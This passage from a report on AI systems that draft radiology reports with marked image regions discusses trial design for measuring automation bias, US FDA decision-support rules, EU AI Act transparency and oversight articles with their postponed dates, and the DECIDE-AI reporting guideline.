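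Trust ratings are still useful alongside error counts. If clinicians give the version that marks regions higher trust ratings but catch fewer errors with it, the hospital learns that its staff won't notice the problem on their own.

### US rules

Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, US law hasn't counted software that supports clinical decisions as a medical device if it meets four criteria, so its maker doesn't need to meet the requirements for devices. One criterion is that the software is intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. Makers hope that a box marking a region of an image will do much the same.

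A grounded model can't use this exemption, however good its boxes are, because another criterion excludes any software that analyses a medical image. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which the US Food and Drug Administration last revised in January 2026, lists locating a suspected nodule as an example of such analysis, so drawing the box is enough to make the software a device.

The same guidance gives two examples of software for radiology reports. In the first, the software uses a radiologist's written findings to propose a summary with a diagnosis. If only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. In the second, the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, and the FDA continues to oversee it. At a town hall in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support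 Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said that this version "fails criterion one".

The FDA's advice on independent review is still informative because it shows what the agency thinks a professional needs. The agency recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the software, which patients the data came from, and what the validation studies found. It also recommends that the software point out missing or corrupted information about the individual patient. Most of this concerns the system's track record, so the advice fits the case for relying on tested performance better than the idea that a clinician can check each output by looking.

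The January revision left the four criteria unchanged because they are in the statute. It added the policy on software that gives a single recommendation, and advice to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the user. The FDA also now considers time pressure only under the criterion on independent review. The agency says automation bias increases in urgent situations because people don't have time to consider other information. It distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act when the software gives no prompt. A trial of grounded reports would have to measure both errors, using false sentences to test for the first and deleted findings to test for the second.

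The FDA doesn't ask for proof that the explanation works, even for software that could qualify for the exemption. In its nonbinding guidance, it says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases.

A grounded model is a device, so it must meet the agency's ordinary requirements for safety and effectiveness. US regulations for some older kinds of image software, such as programs that mark suspicious areas, also call for tests of whether the device improves readers' performance. These regulations come closest to requiring that marks help readers. But such a test can compare readers using the software with readers working alone, so a maker can pass it without showing that the marks add anything to the software's advice.

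### European rules

Article 13 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them to be transparent enough for the organisation using them, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires makers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias.

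Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that made them. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right belongs to the patient, not the clinician, and applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes emergency triage software but not software that drafts radiology reports, so a patient with a wrong report would usually have no claim under Article 86.

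The dates for all three articles have changed since the Act passed, at least in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act because the technical standards that makers need were late. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 13 and 14 will therefore apply to most grounded models from August 2028, a year later than planned. Models already on the market by then won't have to meet the new obligations unless their design changes significantly.

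When Article 86 takes effect is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the general starting date of 2 August 2026 hasn't changed. On that reading, the right to an explanation already exists. But it applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for that classification are postponed, so the right may have little effect before December 2027.

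Medical devices could also face lighter requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new paragraph that lets the European Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes another proposal, from December 2025, that would make the medical device rules the primary framework for such products.

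Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a maker to show that its explanations help people reject wrong output. A maker could use a survey to argue that boxes make a report easier to interpret. However, Article 14 does require oversight to be effective. If a trial found that clinicians caught 40% of false sentences without boxes and 30% with them, a regulator would have good reason to question whether the boxes support that oversight. The technical standards could require such a trial.

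### Reporting the first tests in hospitals

A trial on old scans can't show what happens when clinicians are interrupted, can't open a previous X-ray or have many patients waiting. The next step is a small test in real care, which comes between laboratory tests and large clinical trials. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, lists what researchers should report about this stage in 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones.

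Researchers evaluating a system that produces grounded reports should describe how it presented its output to users, including whether regions appeared at once or only on request. They should report significant errors by the system and its users, and any risk to patients. They should also report how usable the system was, how people's use of it changed with experience, how often users agreed with it, and when they changed their minds because of it.

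DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline and does not set a standard of performance that a model must meet. A team could follow every item and still find that clinicians catch fewer errors when they see the marked regions. It also does not require a comparison group that works without the regions.

Clinicians can agree with a model more often while missing more of its errors. In the example with 1,000 sentences, they accept 915 without regions and 961 with them, but the version with regions leaves more errors in the reports. Researchers can show this by reporting agreement separately for right and wrong output, which again requires a second radiologist to read a random sample of the scans without seeing the drafts. If 10% of sentences are false, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 100 false ones, so the share that clinicians caught would be uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way.
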